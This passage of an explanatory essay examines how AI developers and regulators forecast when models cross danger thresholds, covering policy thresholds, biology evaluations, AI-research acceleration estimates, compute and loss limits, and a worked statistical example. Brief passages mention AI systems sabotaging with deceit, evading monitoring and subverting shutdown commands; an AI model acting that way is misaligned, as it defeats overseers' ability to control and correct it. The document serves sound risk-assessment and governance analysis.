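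Knowing what earns points also helps in interpreting a score. Kan and colleagues include alignment, broadly whether an AI does what people intend, among the eleven fields of GDPx. Astra 6.2 scored 37.6% in that field, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. Those are good behaviours, but Mowshowitz considers the same model badly aligned because of how it treats users' instructions. The score and that judgement could both be right, and the word "alignment" alone would not tell a reader which kind of behaviour had improved.

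When different testers find the same weakness using different tasks, the most likely explanation is that the model's abilities really are uneven. OpenAI's Astra models seem to have such a weakness in software engineering. Lee of Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra was behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering but ahead of it overall, and Kan and colleagues, using their own tasks, found that GPT-6.2 Astra was weak at software engineering.

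Some abilities have only one benchmark so far. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on a robotics benchmark called Ember-0, where the previous record was 20%. One benchmark isn't enough to tell whether the model is really that much better at robotics. If it is, its ECI score didn't predict the improvement, because it only matched Fable 5.2's.

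## Forecasting when a risk threshold will be crossed

Forecasting when AI will become dangerous in a particular way requires deciding what level of ability would be dangerous and estimating when models will reach it. Developers usually set a separate threshold for each danger, while lawmakers tend to start from a single quantity, the computing power used to train a model. In 2026 Anthropic also began to treat the slope of a general index as a possible sign that AI is speeding up its own development.

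### Thresholds in company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework whose current version took effect in July, has four thresholds.

| Danger | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | A model that significantly helps people with a basic technical education to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A model that could stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
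| Sabotage by AI systems | Systems with enough access, independence and capacity for deceit that they could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Systems that can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams (for now, Anthropic assesses only AI research) |

A model can cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others, so the policy works like a coarse profile. Early versions were closer to a single scale, sorting models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic tied the safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad classes of model. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define tests for the next level in advance, arguing that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

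The other leading developers also divide dangers by domain. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a High and a Critical level for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Anthropic's list has no separate row for cyberattacks, although hacking was the ability that most alarmed people when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

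### Two models and the biology thresholds

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower biology threshold, which covers known weapons. In November the company judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had still not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Participants used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders marked their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,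 and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

These figures support different forecasts. The estimated number of working days the model saved nearly doubled in about two months, though nobody actually did the work being estimated. Even the best teams remained near the bottom of the feasibility scale. Anthropic's decision looks right, because the threshold concerns a whole project from design to use, and faster reading and computation can't make an unworkable plan succeed.

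Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what number would have changed it. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell how far the next model is from the threshold, let alone when a model will cross it. He also doubts that this kind of exercise would reveal a sudden change in advance. The decision was already getting harder in June, when Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 called it a much less clear judgement than before.

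When a new model isn't its strongest, Anthropic can partly rely on comparing it with a stronger one. Anthropic ruled out the AI research threshold for Claude Sonnet 5 because the model scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This reasoning is sound if Mythos 5 was itself below the threshold and the evaluations cover the abilities that matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes the weaker claim that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 similarly concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier. Either claim could be true of a model that was the best yet at one dangerous task. Anthropic also tested both Opus models in particular risk areas, so it didn't rely on these overall comparisons alone.

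A general trend can also help when the available tests are too easy to show a model's limits. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that they were not hard enough to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted a roughly on-trend advance.

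### A threshold on the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is partly a threshold on a general scale. Models would cross it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company would also consider it crossed if AI's "aggregate capabilities" were improving, or seemed about to improve, at double the normal rate. The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. Automated research must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to further acceleration.

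The policy illustrates doubling the rate of progress with *effective compute*, which combines computing power with how efficiently developers use it. If each grows threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold. The illustration adopts an interval scale by convention, counting every ninefold increase as the same amount of progress. On another scale, 81-fold growth in a year might fall short of doubling the rate.

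Anthropic has had to clarify this threshold twice. In April, it specified that progress must double, not just researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). In July, it added that AI would not meet the threshold by only making up for a slowdown that had other causes. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a comparable test at its Critical level. A model would meet it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

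To look for such a change, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the card, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not comparable with public ones. Anthropic splits the trend at an earlier model, fits a straight line to each side and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means the trend has become steeper.

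The ratio depends heavily on where the split falls. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, with scores of 100, 107, 114, 121, 128 and 145. If the split is at the fifth model and the lines join the end points, the slope rises from 7 points per release to 17, and the ratio is 2.4. If the split is at the third model, the last large gain is averaged with two smaller ones, so the later slope is 10.3 and the ratio is 1.5. *Overview*, another summary of the card, gives a range of 1.86 to 4.3 for Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which made its score less certain.

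Anthropic attributed that bend to advances by human researchers and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. An index can't show who or what caused the bend, because it measures only how fast models improve.

METR later examined the cause with much more access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold acceleration for Anthropic's models since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident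 that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

A threshold at exactly 2 is hard to apply to evidence like this. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, drew the trend differently and got a figure below 2, finding that METR's data fit quite well with a single jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

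On 10 November Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that the model had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since a rate of progress describes a series of models rather than any one of them. But Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only when the report covers a model that crosses this threshold, so a crossing by the series alone would not trigger that requirement. Mowshowitz disputes the decision on Mythos 5.2, given what METR had reported a few days before. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers,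 but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

The slope did give some warning, since it bent upwards in April, seven months before the filing. That may have been partly luck, if people rather than AI caused most of the early bend.

### Compute, loss and lists of traits

Regulators need a test they can apply before anyone has agreed on how to measure danger, and laws usually use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

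None of these laws treats compute as a complete measure of danger. Under the EU law, a developer can argue that its model's particular characteristics make it safe, and the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, based partly on benchmark results. California requires large developers to publish their own thresholds for catastrophic abilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws.

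Compute is easy to measure early because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, but it is becoming a worse guide to ability as training gets more efficient. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in Chinese, cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in a single training run, and often far less, including models that advanced the frontier. Such models may still fall under the American laws, depending on how their training is added up, because California's definition also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They may well exceed the EU's lower threshold. Still, a compute threshold is an unreliable way to identify the most capable models if those models can be near or below it.

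OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed *pretraining loss* as a shared measure instead. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Unlike compute, it reflects gains in efficiency, and a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it a better basis than compute for this reason. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

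Kaplan responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later and adds many of a model's skills. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a report in Japanese, gives some of his examples, with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Index score |
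|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss but are more than 15 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could change the measured loss by altering how they train or evaluate a model, and that a cap on loss could lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes.

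The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, instead lists traits. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. MeriTalk reports that the ban would extend to dangerous capabilities such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

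A list of traits can identify a dangerous specialist model that needed little compute, because having one trait is enough. The list is less useful for forecasting, because a model either can or can't subvert a shutdown command under given conditions. Unless testers also grade partial success, a series of failures doesn't show how close the next model is to succeeding. The "broad range" clause is also as vague as AGI levels are about which tasks count.

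### An invented forecast

Suppose the best model scores 160 on a general index, the top score rises 15 points a year, and any ability becomes dangerous at 165. A forecaster who has only the index will expect models to reach that threshold in four months.

Now suppose that ten different abilities could be dangerous, each with its own score on the same scale. The scores vary independently, following a normal distribution centered on the index with a standard deviation of 5. Each ability has about a 16% chance of being more than one standard deviation above the index, and therefore already past 165. The chance that all ten are still below 165 is 0.841^10, or about 18%, so the chance that at least one is past it is about 82%.

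If the departures stay the same as the index rises, the ten crossings will be spread over about a year. The first crossing had an even chance of having happened by two months ago, when the index was at 157.5. The last has an even chance of having happened by ten months from now, when the index reaches 172.5. The forecaster's date is in the middle of that period, so it is a good estimate for a typical ability but a bad one for the first to cross.

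The 82% depends on the assumptions. With a standard deviation of 2.5 instead of 5, it would be 21%. If the ten abilities formed two groups of five, and all those in a group departed by the same amount, it would be 29%. Epoch AI's indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity have differed from its general index by only two to four points for recent leading models. A standard deviation of 3 would give 39%. But dangerous abilities could vary more, because developers and testers give some of them much less attention than mathematics or coding.

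The calculation also assumes that the departures are real. If they were only measurement error, every ability would truly be at 160 and none would be dangerous, but the profile would still show at least one past the threshold 82% of the time. The table adds a case where half the variance is real and half is error.

| Share of variance that is real | Profile shows at least one crossing | At least one has really crossed | Share of apparent crossings that are real |
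|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82% | 82% | 100% |
| Half | 82% | 56% | about 33% |
| None | 82% | 0% | 0% |

The three cases produce the same pattern of scores in one round of testing, but a second, independent test of the suspicious abilities can distinguish them. A real lead will usually show up again, whereas an ability whose first result was pure error has only a 16% chance of appearing past the line a second time.

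### What a scale hides and what a profile hides

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of an early crossing in one domain. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and found that the model was a major advance at building exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that the model fit the general trend, given its size and the time since earlier models, but had crossed a frightening level in cybersecurity. Anthropic's index showed the model above the earlier trend, so a forecaster might have noticed something, but couldn't have learned from the score alone that the danger was in hacking.

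A profile is worse than a single scale at revealing broad acceleration. In the invented example, suppose that every ability starts improving by 20 points a year instead of 15. After a year, each is 5 points above its old trend. Each measurement has a standard deviation of 5, so the rise in any one ability could easily be measurement error. If the errors are independent, the average of all ten abilities has a standard error of 1.6, so a 5-point rise in the average is more than three standard errors and hard to dismiss as measurement error.

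Some dangers need several abilities at once. If a danger requires three of the ten to be past 165, the chance that they already are is 0.4%, not 16%, and the even-odds date is about three months after the forecaster's. Warnings based on an index therefore tend to come too late for dangers that need any one of many abilities, and too early for dangers that need several. A profile can be used to correct both errors, but only if someone has worked out which abilities are dangerous in combination. Separate thresholds for each ability can miss an attack that combines moderate skill at hacking, persuasion and planning, none of which looks alarming alone.

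A profile can only include abilities that people have thought of. A general index doesn't measure the others either, but a large rise in the index is a reason to suspect that untested abilities have improved too, to the extent that they tend to improve along with the tested ones. This is one reason to be cautious with a new model that does much better than its predecessors on everything people tested.

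### Starting tests with a scale and deciding with a profile

A rise in the general index could trigger testing, and a developer could then use the profile of results across domains to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. A false alarm from the index leads only to some unnecessary testing, so the developer can set the trigger early. Withholding a model or restricting its use has much more serious consequences and needs more specific evidence.

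Suppose testers in the example want no more than a 10% chance that any of the ten abilities is already dangerous when they begin. They must then start when the index is at 153.5, about 11.5 points below the danger level of 165. The frontier passed that point more than five months ago. At 15 points a year, the index takes nine months to rise from 153.5 to 165. If progress doubled to 30 points a year, the rise would take less than five months, but testing would also start sooner, which wouldn't happen with a fixed schedule of annual tests.

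From October 2024, Anthropic's policy used a trigger of this kind, calling for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made in later training. At the ninefold yearly growth in its more recent example, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, or less than four at double that pace. The current policy requires an extra risk analysis when the company publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. The EU's AI Act also resembles a two-stage process, since its compute threshold creates only a presumption.

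One objection is that a model specialized in a dangerous field may never reach the general score that triggers full testing. A model with an index score of 150 could score 170 in biology because its developer trained it on biological data. The open model GLM-5.3 could already exploit flaws in Firefox while half a year behind the leading models. Developers could reduce this risk by giving every model a short test in each dangerous field, however low its general score, and by testing fully whenever they train a model for such a field. This would complicate the first stage, which would no longer rely on one number.

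It is also hard to know how early to start. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer of six times the effective compute, so that tests would give warning before a larger model became dangerous. A year later, Anthropic reported that in one domain its evaluations had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. The 11.5-point margin looks precise only because the example supplies the standard deviation. For real dangerous abilities, forecasters would have to estimate it from past models, in which the largest departures, the ones that matter most, are the rarest.

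Compute and loss are available sooner than an index score, but they capture less of what later training adds. A developer could use compute or loss to schedule the first tests and an index to schedule the rest, though the developer would have an incentive to favour whichever measure had changed least. Kaplan's proposal, as oaoage describes it, is to track overall capability alongside the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

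The second stage can also fail. If the hardest available tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's capability, as happened to METR with Mythos 5, the testers have to rely on the general trend, so the decision still depends on the scale. Anthropic wrote in February that ruling out its AI research threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It would help to write down, before testing a model, which results would count as a crossing. That would answer Mowshowitz's question about the biology exercise and make it harder to change the threshold after seeing the scores.

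A profile alone can't settle whether a threshold on the pace of progress has been crossed, because the danger is general acceleration. The decision has to rest partly on the scale, and the profile helps show how widespread the acceleration is. General acceleration is likely if every domain has sped up, but the index may be overstating it if only coding and mathematics have. The news agency AP (2026) reported METR's finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate was about well-specified tasks, a qualification that a profile would keep visible.

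Both stages also have to start from the most capable model, even if it is unreleased. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that an unreleased Anthropic model scores 186.3 on the company's version of the ECI, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, the gap is nearly three months of progress. Outsiders who wait for a public score will therefore start late, and a model that speeds up research inside a company can matter before its release.

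Testing also takes time. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on their assessment at Anthropic. At 29 points a year, the frontier would have moved about six points while they worked, which is more than the distance to the danger level in the invented example.
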